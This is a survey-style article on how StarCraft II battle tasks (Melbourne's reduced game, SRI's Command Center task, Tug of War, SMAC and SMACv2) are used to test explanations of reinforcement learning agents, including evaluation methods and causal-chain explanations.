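# StarCraft II combat tasks as a testbed for explaining reinforcement learning agents

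## Why StarCraft II battles are used to test explanations

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain to people what a trained agent does and why. An agent here is a program that has learned by trial and error how to act in an environment. Since about 2019, several research groups have tested their explanation methods on small battles in StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. The agent commands a small force of soldiers, tanks or aircraft against an opposing force that tries to destroy it, usually controlled by the game's own scripted player.

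An explanation such as "the infantry avoided the centre because siege tanks were guarding it" may describe something the agent's network computed, state a fact about the game that holds whoever is playing, or be a story that a spectator reads into the replay. The wording is the same in each case, so only further evidence can distinguish them. StarCraft II appeals to researchers partly because it makes some of that evidence easy to get.

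### How a reinforcement learning agent decides

At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of the situation (where the units are, how healthy they are), and picks an action. It then collects a reward, a number that the designers of the task attach to what happened. For battles in the original StarCraft, Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016), in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, proposed the damage inflicted minus the damage suffered. What the agent should maximise is the total over a whole episode, here one battle from start to finish. Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Growing Action Spaces*, write this total, the return, as

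R = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

The learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions, is its policy. Many agents also learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the total future reward from state s, or Q-values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward if the agent takes action a now. The best achievable Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

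Q\*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, averaged over random outcomes (the E). Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts from poor estimates and uses each batch of experience to bring the two sides of the equation closer together. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly and learn V(s) alongside it.

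Suppose the Q-value for attacking is 12 and for retreating 9. These values show which action the agent prefers and by how much, but the 12 could come from a weak enemy, a nearby ally or a quirk of training. The network's internals don't readily show the reason either. The network that Usunier and colleagues built describes each unit with 17 features, passes each unit's features through two layers of 100 artificial neurons, pools the results over all units and runs them through two more layers to score one candidate order. They chose this design because it could represent the answers to useful questions, such as how many units already have the same target. But training only adjusts the connections to raise the reward, so these answers need not be stored in an identifiable place or labelled. An explanation method therefore has to construct reasons from the network's outputs, its internal values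 or the agent's behaviour.

### The game and the size of its battles

In a full match of StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct production buildings, raise an army and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and each player sees little beyond the area around their own units. Players and researchers distinguish macromanagement, which covers the economy and overall strategy, from micromanagement, which is the control of individual units or groups during a fight. Micromanagement includes deciding whom to shoot, when to step back and where to stand. Combat tasks for research usually leave out the economy and give each side a ready-made force.

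Even a single battle can involve a very large number of possible actions. Usunier and colleagues worked with StarCraft: Brood War, an expansion of the first StarCraft game, and one of their scenarios put 15 Marines (basic infantry) against 16. Each Marine could move in one of eight directions or attack one of 16 enemies, so it had 24 possible orders. Together the 15 had 24¹⁵ joint actions at the start of the battle, about 5 × 10²⁰, and the program picked one roughly 2.6 times a second. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of units. The full StarCraft II game has fewer possible actions per step, which Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) estimate at about 10⁸ in their paper *StarCraft II*, because a program using their interface issues one point-and-click command at a time instead of an order to every unit at once.

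People tend to ask why an agent took one action and not another. Answering with a contrastive explanation requires someone to choose the other action, which is difficult when there are 24¹⁵ possible actions, too many for anyone to list.

StarCraft players use "focus fire" to mean concentrating shots on one enemy until it dies, and "overkill" to mean assigning more shooters than the kill needs. Usunier and colleagues used both terms to describe their trained agents in battles of 15 Wraiths (fighter aircraft) against 17. One agent had learned to focus fire, but six hits destroy a Wraith, so it wasted nine of its 15 opening shots. They found another agent's strategy "hard to decipher". Their best guess was that it attacked the nearest target, though they thought it likely that training had never settled on a strategy. "Focus fire" describes how the shots look to a spectator. Neither that label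 nor the number of hits needed to destroy a Wraith establishes that the network tracks how much health a target has left.

### The argument for StarCraft II

Pocius, Neal and Fern (2019), in *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, made the most direct case for testing explanations on StarCraft II battles. The usual test tasks at the time were Atari games, where an agent nudges a joystick many times a second. They argued that a single nudge generally has little effect on the final outcome, so the average user would learn very little from an explanation of it. Many of these games also lack built-in high-level concepts on which to base an explanation. DeepMind and Blizzard had already released StarCraft II mini-games for research, which were short scenarios on small maps, but Pocius, Neal and Fern thought these exercised only low-level micromanagement.

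They built three constrained mini-games of their own in which each action is a decision of some weight:

- In the tactical task the agent has five Marauders (armoured infantry) in the centre of the map and an enemy group of three random units in each quadrant. It chooses which group to attack, the fight plays out, and it chooses again until its own force is dead.
- In the macro-management task two agents decide, about every five seconds of game time, whether to produce units at once, put up a building that will keep producing them, or invest in the economy. The units attack on their own.
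- In the fog-of-war task each of two agents invests in one of three army types, each strong against one of the others and weak against another. An agent can also spend a turn scouting the opponent's base or blocking the opponent's scout.

The tasks were chosen based on an earlier study in which people assessing StarCraft agents kept looking for four kinds of decisions: producing, fighting, moving and scouting.

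Pocius and colleagues also explained the agent's choices in the tactical task. They split the reward into components, one for damage to each type of enemy unit, and had the agent learn a Q-value for each. To compare actions A and B in state s, they computed Qᵢ(s, A) − Qᵢ(s, B) for each component i. In their example, the agent attacked the bottom-left group instead of the top-left one because the expected reward for damaging Marines was higher. These differences come from the estimates the agent acts on, so they are closer to its decision process than any reading of a replay. They do not show why the expected reward for damaging Marines is higher in that corner. The paper is a two-page student abstract and reports no test with people, so only argument supports its claim that such tasks suit explanation.

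That argument also counts against a lot of later work. In SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a separate agent controls each unit and decides on single steps and shots, which is the fine-grained control that Pocius and colleagues wanted to avoid. One solution is to keep the battle but make the orders less detailed. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) had their agent give one order to all units of a type, with destinations on a coarse grid, so that an action looks more like a commander's decision.

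Sequeira and colleagues of the research institute SRI International say in a footnote that they chose StarCraft II because it is widely used, its scenarios are easy to edit and tools for it are available. They add that their method does not depend on the game. These tools include the interface from Vinyals and colleagues, which gives a program the battlefield as a stack of grids, each with a stated meaning such as unit type, hit points or owner, whereas raw pixels have no such labels. The game's map editor also stores the permitted actions, the rewards and the time limit in a single file, which another group can load to get an identical task.

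The ease of editing StarCraft II maps has a benefit and a drawback. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses StarCraft II only as a simulation framework and describes two custom maps, made because they were "better suited for explainability" than the default scenario. Such maps are sensible for testing whether a method can work at all, but a good result on them is weaker evidence about tasks that weren't designed with explanation in mind.

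Perhaps the largest advantage of StarCraft II battles is that the units have names and players know what each is good at. In the SRI scenarios, a Banshee is an aircraft that ignores terrain, and the enemy has nothing that can shoot at aircraft. An agent that first captures the building that supplies Banshees has therefore secured a force that cannot lose. Researchers can state this reason for capturing the building in one sentence before any training begins. But an explanation that mentions Banshees can mislead, because it will sound right to a player even if the network responds to something else.

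Researchers can also rerun a battle with one thing changed to test a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in a different state or after a different action. Accounts differ on how exact these reruns are. Vinyals and colleagues call the game mostly deterministic and suggest that fixing a random seed can remove or reduce the remaining randomness in weapon timing and update order. Sequeira and colleagues found some randomness in individual units that they could not control, enough to change the precise outcome of a battle. Comparing repeated runs is therefore safer than comparing two single runs.

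### What the game costs

StarCraft II is closed-source commercial software. In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) criticize SMAC for requiring a download of about 3.7 GB and keeping the whole game running during training, although it uses only a fraction of the game's features. Creating a new scenario requires learning a proprietary map editor, and people who do not know the game find it hard to get started. In *Two-Bridge*, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) report that support for Linux, the system on most large computing clusters, remains unstable and that future work depends on Blizzard's program files staying available.

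Because StarCraft II's engine is closed, Michalski and colleagues could not look up how units move when they wrote an open-source imitation of SMAC. They had to reconstruct the movement by trial and error, with help from a public wiki. One behavior they had to imitate was that units automatically step aside to avoid bumping into each other. This matters for explanation because the engine causes some of the movement in a replay, and a spectator could easily mistake a sidestep for a tactic.

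SMAC has also become easy. Panda and colleagues cite work in which many algorithms win nearly every battle in most of its scenarios. This is a problem for developing better agents, but less so for explanation research, since it is reasonable to want to explain a competent agent. Their other complaint, which is more relevant here, is that win rate doesn't show how an agent fights. Two agents with similar win rates may fight quite differently, one by focusing fire and another by using the terrain. On their own map, where each episode ends in one of four recorded outcomes, most failures were timeouts rather than lost fights.

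Viewers' experience with the game can also affect the results. Someone who has never played may not know that a Banshee flies, and an explanation that assumes this knowledge will fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. An experienced player may predict the agent's next move from knowledge of the game without using the explanation. A study that mixes the two groups, or does not record each viewer's experience, will be hard to interpret.

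### How researchers judge an explanation

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people whether they liked it, trusted it or felt they understood. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that these ratings are useful for learning what people prefer but cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone do anything. The 90-person StarCraft II study in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* had already treated better understanding of the agent and a higher opinion of the explanation as separate hypotheses.

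An experiment on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man suggests how far they can diverge. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents with different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations from four methods and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

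| What the explanation showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Only the video clearly beat chance across the goals. The reward forecast did well mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%). Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could get the answer from the minus sign. How well participants said they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, and with the next-action description, more confident answers were less often right. The ranking of methods might well differ in a StarCraft battle. The warning about self-reported understanding seems more likely to apply there too, since it does not obviously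 depend on Ms. Pac-Man.

Task prediction asks a person to say what the agent will do next, and anyone who can run the policy can check the answer. Gyevnar and Towers list its weaknesses: the next action may be easy to guess, it reveals little when an episode has hundreds of steps, and the explanation must not give it away. They recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, which seems essential in a game where a knowledgeable viewer can guess well unaided. A harder variant asks what change to the state would make the agent act differently. Researchers can also use the policy to find this answer, although finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation.

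In fault-finding tasks, people look for mistakes in the agent's play, with or without an explanation to help them. This is closer to what an engineer would want from an explanation. If people find more mistakes with the explanation, it is useful for that task. This does not quite show that it is accurate, because a viewer can recognise a blunder from the rules of the game without knowing what in the network produced it. The researchers also need an independent standard for what counts as a mistake.

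Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches what the agent computes or does, and measuring it requires no human participants. It matters most for surrogate models, which are simpler models that researchers fit to imitate the agent and then study in its place. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a readable "student" policy that learns from an opaque "teacher", with tests on StarCraft II battles in which the agent controls up to eight Marines. The method aims to keep the student consistent with the teacher, because an explanation drawn from a student that acts differently would describe the wrong agent. A student with high average fidelity could still differ from the teacher at the step that decides the battle, and a very faithful student may be too large for anyone to read.

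The remaining test uses an agent whose reasons the researchers already know. Sequeira and colleagues wrote an expert policy by hand as a ranked list of rules, the first of which is to attack the enemy base directly if the central lane is open and the base has no defenders. They could then check whether their method, working only from recorded battles, recovered descriptions that fit the rules. This test comes closest to comparing an explanation with a known correct answer. But hand-written rules already use the concepts in which the explanation will be phrased, so they are easier to explain than a neural network. The SRI group also trained a network on the same task, but it never played as well as the hand-written expert and had no list of rules to check an explanation against.

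## What the agent sees, controls and is rewarded for

Knowing what a task lets the agent observe and do rules out some explanations of its behavior before anyone examines its network. "It attacked because the enemy was weak" can only be right if the agent had some way of observing the enemy's strength. Likewise, an agent that cannot give orders to individual soldiers cannot have decided to pull back a wounded one, even if a wounded soldier walks away from the fight.

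Most work on explaining StarCraft II agents uses four families of tasks: the University of Melbourne's cut-down version of the full game, SRI International's battles over an enemy headquarters, Oregon State University's Tug of War game, and SMAC. All four have an opposing force, but the agent's decisions range from buying a building to aiming a single shot.

### Melbourne's reduced one-against-one game

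Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, reduced the full two-player match to four actions and nine state variables. Their agent plays on the game's default map against the scripted opponent that comes with StarCraft II. It can build a supply depot (which raises the limit on how many units it may own), build a barracks (which trains infantry), train an offensive unit, or attack. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the nine variables, taken from the graph of causes and effects that the Melbourne group drew to generate its explanations:

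- **Economy:** the number of workers, of supply depots and of barracks.
- **Own army:** the number of units, their health and their location.
- **Enemy:** its location, the number of units destroyed and the number of buildings destroyed.

The agent earns reward for destroying enemy units and buildings, according to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same game. So the last two variables count exactly what the agent is rewarded for.

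The Melbourne group's adversarial scenario is mostly a building and training task. Three of the four actions produce something, and the only combat decision is when to attack. The agent does no micromanagement because it cannot choose a target, pull back a damaged Marine or position its army during a fight.

None of the nine variables records how many units the enemy has left or how healthy they are. In one worked example from Madumal and colleagues, the state is 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 army units, with 10 units and seven buildings destroyed so far. An explanation built from these variables can include the 22 army units. If the enemy had only five units left, a person watching the video might take that as the reason for the agent's action, but the explanation could not include it.

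It is less clear whether the agent's network saw only these nine variables. The survey describes the reduction as made "for the purpose of generating the explanations", so the network could have seen more. But Madumal and colleagues describe the nine as belonging to the agent's model, and their results list nine state features for the task, so it seems more likely that the network saw only these. If it saw more, the explanations might be unable to express some of the agent's actual reasons.

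The trained agent's behaviour also seems to be very simple. For their later study the Melbourne group fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions about the state, to imitate the agent. They limited it to four end points, one per action, and it still predicted the agent's next action about 97% of the time. A tree with four end points contains only three questions, so it can consult at most three of the nine variables. (The 97% would be less impressive if the agent repeats one action most of the time.)

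The two custom maps in the same study make rather different demands:

- In the rescue scenario the agent has five actions. It must find a missing unit and fly it back to base, using an armed unit to protect the aircraft, and its reward is the number of missing units it saves.
- In the collaborative scenario a fissure divides the map between the agent, which has five actions, and a human participant, who has four. Together they construct a series of buildings that leads to an "elite" unit, which the person then transports to a base.

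On the rescue map, the agent does some fighting or avoids enemies. The objective on the collaborative map is to build and transport things, so its results are weak evidence about combat.

### SRI's battle for the Command Center

SRI's task has two versions. Sequeira and colleagues used the strategy version to extract strategies from recorded battles. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) used the competence version to find out where an agent plays confidently and where it struggles.

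In both versions, the agent starts with a group of infantry at the bottom of the map and has to destroy the enemy's Command Center, a headquarters building at the top. Three lanes lead upwards, and obstacles may block any of them. Each side lane contains a guarded building, called a secondary objective. If the agent destroys the guards, the building disappears and reinforcements usually take its place.

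The strategy version draws the details of each battle at random:

- The agent gets either Marines or Marauders, as many as a fixed budget will buy.
- Impassable terrain blocks each lane with probability 0.5, independently of the others.
- Two siege tanks, dug in as artillery, guard the Command Center with probability 0.5.
- Enemy Hellbats (vehicles with flamethrowers) arrive with probability 0.5, at a random step between 20 and 100.
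- The two secondary objectives are different buildings from a set of four. A Barracks yields more infantry, a Factory yields siege tanks, a Starport yields Banshees, and an Engineering Bay yields nothing.

In a quarter of all starts, the centre lane is open and no siege tanks guard the Command Center, so the agent can walk up and attack. In one start out of eight, all three lanes are blocked and only Banshees, which fly over terrain, can reach the target. Half of all starts have no Starport to supply Banshees. If the draws for terrain and buildings are independent, about one battle in 16 is therefore unwinnable by design. An agent that wanders in one of these battles isn't necessarily confused, because no action can win.

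The agent observes the battlefield as a stack of labelled grids (192 by 144 cells in the competence version), so unlike the Melbourne agent, it can observe the enemy's units directly. A separate program later computes summaries such as "close to the enemy" or "at an advantage" for use in explanations. The agent does not receive these summaries, so an explanation phrased in these terms is a translation, and the network may or may not compute anything equivalent.

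Since all units of a type share one order, the agent commands at most four groups (Marines, Marauders, siege tanks and Banshees) and cannot send half of its Marines left and half right. In the strategy version, the available orders are:

- move to one of 24 grid cells and ignore enemies on the way;
- move to one of the 24 cells and fight any enemies on the way;
- go after the closest enemy of a chosen type and ignore other types;
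- do nothing.

That makes at least 50 possible orders per unit type and more than six million combinations for four types. But the game ignores orders to types the agent doesn't have, and the agent starts with just one, so the real number of choices is often no more than a few dozen.

The competence version has fewer actions. The agent can target the nearest enemy of a chosen type, move to one of nine fixed locations while ignoring enemies, or do nothing. It can't order the Marines to move and fight on the way, which affects how to interpret a replay. If the Marines walk past an enemy squad in the strategy version, the agent has chosen that over walking the same route and fighting. In the competence version, every movement order ignores enemies, so walking past the squad is weaker evidence that the agent chose to avoid a fight, though it could still have targeted the squad instead of moving.

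The two versions also differ in their rewards. Both give a large reward for destroying the Command Center, a reward for destroying enemy units, a penalty for losing units and a small penalty for every time step. The amounts for units are proportional to what the units cost in the game. The competence version adds a fifth component, a reward for gaining units, so an agent that captures a Starport is rewarded as soon as the Banshees appear, whether or not it uses them. In the strategy version, the agent is rewarded for killing the guards, but the Banshees add to its reward only through what they do later.

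The natural explanation, "it captured the Starport because Banshees can destroy the Command Center", is better supported in the strategy version, because in the competence version the agent could have learned to capture buildings for the immediate reward. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could remove the fifth component, retrain the agent and see whether it still tries to capture the Starport.

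Episodes in the strategy version end after 250 steps if neither side has won. The random arrival of the Hellbats depends on time, but Sequeira and colleagues consider only policies that act on the current state, without a clock. Such an agent cannot learn "wait until step 100, when the danger has passed", so that explanation would be wrong even if it fitted the timing in the replay.

### Oregon State's Tug of War

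Researchers at Oregon State University designed Tug of War as a two-player game inside StarCraft II. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Before each wave, a player picks a lane and buys production buildings for it. The buildings then send out units, which walk towards the enemy base and fight whatever they meet. The three types of unit have a rock-paper-scissors relationship, so the right purchase depends on what the opponent has. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases.

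The agent decides where to invest, what to invest in and how much. It never gives orders to units. If the replay shows Marines concentrating their fire in the bottom lane, the game engine did that, so an explanation of the agent should not mention it.

A building keeps producing units in later waves, so a purchase can look pointless at first and decide the game several waves later. It is therefore natural to explain purchases by their expected consequences, as the Oregon State group did. In this respect the task is much like the mini-games of Pocius and colleagues, where each action is a significant decision.

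### SMAC, with one agent per unit

In SMAC, each allied unit has its own agent, and the opposing units follow the game's built-in scripts. An agent observes only what is within its sight range of 9 game distance units. For each visible unit, it observes the distance, relative position, health, shield (extra protection that some units have) and unit type. It also observes its own health, shield and type. It can move north, south, east or west, attack a particular enemy, or stop. A dead agent can only choose "no-op", which does nothing. Medivacs, which are medical aircraft, heal allies instead of attacking enemies.

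These tasks are micromanagement in the strict sense, in which each unit gets its own orders. In a battle of eight Marines against eight, each Marine has up to 13 useful orders: four moves, eight attacks (one for each enemy) and stop. The team therefore has up to 13⁸ joint actions, or about 816 million.

The agents share a single team reward, which doesn't show which unit earned it. The reward is "shaped", meaning that the agents receive some of it during the fight for damaging and killing enemies, rather than all of it at the end.

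Besides automatic sidesteps, the engine adds other movement to a SMAC replay. SMAC sets the attack range to 6 for every unit, including units whose weapons do not reach that far. According to *StarCraft+* (2025), a benchmark that keeps SMAC's sight and attack ranges, if an agent orders an attack from beyond its weapon's range, the game makes the unit walk up to the target and start firing once it is close enough. So when a spectator sees a soldier chase an enemy across the field, the agent's network may only have repeated "attack enemy 3".

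The most common training approach gives the learning algorithm the full state of the battle, but afterwards each agent has to act on its own observations. An explanation that draws on the full state can therefore cite an enemy that the agent could not see when it acted. However, an enemy that has moved out of sight may still influence a decision, because the agents have some memory. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) defines each agent's policy over its whole history of observations.

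In a scenario called 6h_vs_8z, Jo and colleagues counted how often their agents moved and attacked at different points in training. Early on the agents mostly moved, and later they attacked more and won more. Jo and colleagues describe the early agents as tending to prioritise survival. That is an interpretation of the counts, since agents that have not yet learned when attacking is useful might produce similar ones.

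### The tasks side by side

| | Melbourne's reduced game | SRI's Command Center task | Tug of War | SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observations** | Nine variables, mostly counts of the agent's own units and buildings | Grid of the battlefield with type, owner and health of units | Bases, buildings and units in two lanes | Units within a range of 9: distance, position, health, shield, type |
| **Actions** | Build depot, build barracks, train unit, attack | Move, target an enemy type, do nothing; one version adds moving and fighting on the way | Buy production buildings for a lane | Move in four directions, attack a chosen enemy, stop, no-op |
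| **Reward** | Enemy units and buildings destroyed | Command Center destroyed, units killed and lost, time cost; one version adds units gained | Winning or losing | Shared by the team, for damage, kills and victory |
| **Who controls what** | One agent runs the base and the army | One agent gives one order per unit type | One agent buys; units fight by themselves | One agent per unit |
| **Source of randomness** | Opponent's play and the game engine | Starting units, terrain, guards, buildings, reinforcements | Opponent's purchases and the game engine | Very little: each map fixes the units and where they start |

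### Policies that know little more than the time

Because SMAC lacks randomness, agents can win battles while observing almost nothing about them. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) showed this in *SMACv2* by training agents that received almost no information except the current time step. Such a policy is called open-loop because events in the battle don't affect its decisions. It follows a fixed schedule, such as going east at step 1 and attacking enemy 2 at step 9. These agents still won a non-trivial share of their battles on a number of SMAC maps, and did well on some.

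A fixed schedule of actions can work because the same units start in the same places every time and the game is close to deterministic. If the team repeats its opening moves, the scripted enemy will respond in nearly the same way, so a schedule that won once will probably win again.

The result shows that on some maps ordinary SMAC agents wouldn't have to use their observations, but it doesn't prove that they ignore the enemy. Training may well lead them to use what they observe. But because their policies depend on their history, they could also learn to count steps and follow a schedule.

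For explanations the consequence is uncomfortable. Imagine a map on which the nearest enemy always drops below a third of its health at step 10, and an agent that always switches to a new target at step 11. Two rules fit every recording:

1. Switch targets when the enemy's health is below a third.
2. Switch targets at step 11.

The first rule responds to enemy health, while the second steps through a fixed sequence of actions based on elapsed time. If a researcher fits a surrogate model to the recordings with enemy health as an input but not time, the model will recover the first rule and match the agent's recorded actions perfectly. If the agent actually follows the second rule, that explanation is false, and more data from the same map won't reveal the error. Asking people to predict the agent's next action won't reveal it either, because both rules give the same correct prediction.

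Let π(a | h, t) be the probability that the agent takes action a when the enemy's health is h and the time step is t. An explanation that cites enemy health describes the agent's decision only if changing h while holding t fixed changes this probability. On a fixed map, h is nearly a function of t, so recordings contain almost no cases in which one changes without the other, and the researcher has to create them. The same is true of the enemy's position and any other feature that follows the same course in every battle.

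There are at least three ways to do this:

- **Edit the observation.** Feed the network an altered health value at a given step and check whether it still prefers the same action. This is cheap, but the altered observation may be one that never occurs in play, and networks can react strangely to those.
- **Edit the battle.** Start some units with less health, and see whether the agent's orders change or only the outcome. This keeps the situation realistic, although many things then change at once.
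- **Train an open-loop agent on the same map.** If it wins about as often as the ordinary agent, the map gives little reason to believe any explanation that depends on observations. If it always loses, such explanations become more plausible, though each one still needs its own test.

Research on robustness already uses the first two kinds of edit, for a different purpose. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained SMAC teams with 10 to 20% less starting health, and with one or two allied units disabled. Disabling a unit hurt most methods badly. This could happen because a team had learned a schedule for a fixed line-up, or because it watches the battle closely but depends on every member. A record of how the remaining agents' orders changed would help distinguish these explanations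 better than the win rate does.

The same paper masks parts of what the agents observe. In one example with a single agent and seven teammates, it masks 35 numbers, five for each teammate. To choose them, Lee and colleagues estimated how much information each number in the agent's observation carries about its teammates' actions, and the highest-scoring numbers were those that encode the teammates. This is a sensible check that the masking removes information about the teammates. But the estimate measures how the observation responds to the teammates, which depends largely on the environment. It doesn't show whether the agent's policy uses those numbers, which is what an explanation has to establish.

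The other tasks vary in how exposed they are to this problem. SRI's task randomizes lanes, guards and buildings, so no single schedule can win in every scenario, and its policies are not given a clock. The Melbourne game may be more vulnerable because it uses a single default map, and the numbers of depots, barracks and soldiers tend to grow as a match goes on. It could be hard to tell whether the agent attacked because it had 18 units or because it always attacks at that point in the match. The Melbourne agent's reliance on its nine variables would need the same kind of test.

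### SMACv2, and which version researchers use now

Ellis and colleagues responded to their own finding by building SMACv2, which randomises unit types and starting positions in each battle. The nearest enemy at a given step may now be a different kind of unit in a different place, so an agent has to react to what it observes to succeed, rather than follow a fixed schedule of actions.

This makes explanations that cite the enemy's health or position more believable in general, but it doesn't confirm any particular one. An agent could react to the enemy's position and ignore its health, or mostly follow its teammates. Randomised battles make it easier to catch an explanation that cites the wrong feature, because health and time are no longer so closely correlated and a surrogate model fitted to the wrong one will start making mistakes.

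Recent work still uses the original SMAC maps. Jo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report their main StarCraft results on six of the harder maps and use SMACv2 as an additional test. Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) do the same with six other SMAC maps, and note that SMACv2's greater randomness lowers win rates even when nobody is attacking the agents' observations. Both papers come from the same laboratory at UNIST in South Korea, so they are weak evidence about the field as a whole. *StarCraft+*, from December 2025, also uses SMAC's original ranges.

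One reason to keep the old maps is that some are still difficult, so the complaint that SMAC has become too easy doesn't apply to all of them. QMIX, a standard algorithm for training such teams, won only about 44% of battles on average across the six maps that Jo and colleagues used, and their own method won about 73%. A low win rate alone doesn't rule out an open-loop solution, though, because a winning schedule may exist but be hard for the algorithm to find.

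Another reason to use the original maps is that new results can be compared with years of earlier ones. This is a fair argument for people who develop algorithms, but a weaker one for people who develop explanations. They want to know why an agent acted, and on a fixed map the elapsed time remains a possible explanation until someone has tested for it.

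## Causal chains as answers to why and why not

Suppose the agent in the Melbourne group's reduced game orders a supply depot instead of a barracks, and a viewer asks why. Madumal and colleagues answer with a chain of causes and effects from the action to the reward, in which more depots allow more soldiers, who destroy more of the enemy. The group knew of no earlier work that explained reinforcement learning agents with a causal model.

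### Structural causal models

The chains come from a structural causal model, a formalism that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used to define causes and explanations. The model has exogenous variables, whose values are set outside it, and endogenous variables. Each endogenous variable X has a structural equation F(X) that computes its value from other variables. In the model's causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it.

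*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. Rain is exogenous because nothing the robot does affects it. Whether the user has coffee is endogenous:

user has coffee = (robot has coffee) and (robot is at the user's location)

An actual cause of an event is a set of variable values such that the event would not happen in some alternative situation where those values were different. Here the two conditions together are the cause. An explanation consists of the causes that the listener doesn't already know. The listener's knowledge matters in StarCraft II, because "you need a barracks to train Marines" explains nothing to someone who plays the game. Madumal and colleagues assume they have no information about what the viewer knows.

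*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a structural causal model can represent any environment in which an agent learns. This claim does not cover the agent's policy, which is separate from the environment.

### Giving each arrow an action

An ordinary structural causal model has one equation per variable. But the number of soldiers the agent will have in a moment depends on what it does now, so Madumal and colleagues give a variable one equation for each action that can change it. They call the result an action influence model. Each arrow in its graph carries an action, and F(X, A) is the equation for variable X when the agent takes action A. For example:

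F(army size, train) = some function of the number of depots and the number of barracks

Depots and barracks affect the army's size only when the agent trains a unit, so those two arrows carry the label "train".

The graph for the StarCraft II agent connects the task's nine variables. An arrow labelled "build supply depot" runs from workers to depots. Arrows labelled "attack" run from the army's size, health and location, and from the enemy's location, to the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. Those two numbers have no outgoing arrows, so they are by definition the reward variables.

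To explain why the agent built a depot, an algorithm starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until they end:

depots → army size → units destroyed, buildings destroyed

A complete explanation lists every variable on this path with its current value. Long chains would overwhelm people, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the variable that the action changes (the immediate reason), the variables just before the reward, and the reward variables (the goal). The depot chain is so short that its complete and minimally complete explanations are identical.

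The arrows in this chain belong to different actions. A depot leads to more soldiers only if the agent later trains them, and the soldiers destroy something only if the agent later attacks. The explanation therefore depends on two future decisions that the model doesn't predict. (The Melbourne group's next method tries to predict one of them.)

### Fitting the equations to recorded play

The researchers draw the arrows by hand, without loops, and an algorithm fits the equations while the agent trains. It stores each step of play as

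eₜ = (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁)

that is, the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches of these records and uses each one to update only the equations for the action in that record. If the agent ordered a depot, the record updates only the depot equation, whose single input is the number of workers. With linear regression, the equation has the form

depots at the next step ≈ w₀ + w₁ × workers

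and the regression finds the weights w₀ and w₁.

An equation that leaves out the current number of depots can capture how many depots this agent usually has when it has 12 workers, but it cannot express the game's rule that a finished depot adds one to the total, however many workers there are. The fitted numbers therefore seem to mix the rules of the game with the agent's habits, and an agent with a different style would probably produce different numbers on the same map.

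Madumal and colleagues treat the equations as approximations that need only be accurate enough to explain individual decisions. They consider it much easier to specify the arrows by hand than to learn a full model of the game.

### "Why not build barracks?"

In their worked example, the agent has built a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The method has four steps:

1. **Record the actual state.** The agent has one depot (S = 1), 12 workers, two barracks and 22 army units.
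2. **Find both chains.** The chain for the actual action starts at depots. The chain for the alternative starts at barracks. Both continue through army size to the numbers destroyed.
3. **Construct a counterfactual state**, in which building a barracks would have been the right choice. It has three depots (S = 3) and is otherwise the same.
4. **Keep only what differs.** The result is S = 1 against S = 3, together with the rewards that the actual action leads to.

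A template turns the causal chain into a sentence: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

It isn't clear where the 3 comes from. Under the formal definition, variables before the alternative action keep their current values, and the equations compute the variables after it. Depots do not come after barracks in the chain, so S should have stayed at 1. Madumal and colleagues also say that the example needs the "optimal/maximum value" of S at that moment. The 3 most likely comes from the depot equation, which would mean that an agent with 12 workers normally has about three depots. The explanation would then mean "it had fewer depots than it usually has at this stage", which describes the agent and could be quite informative.

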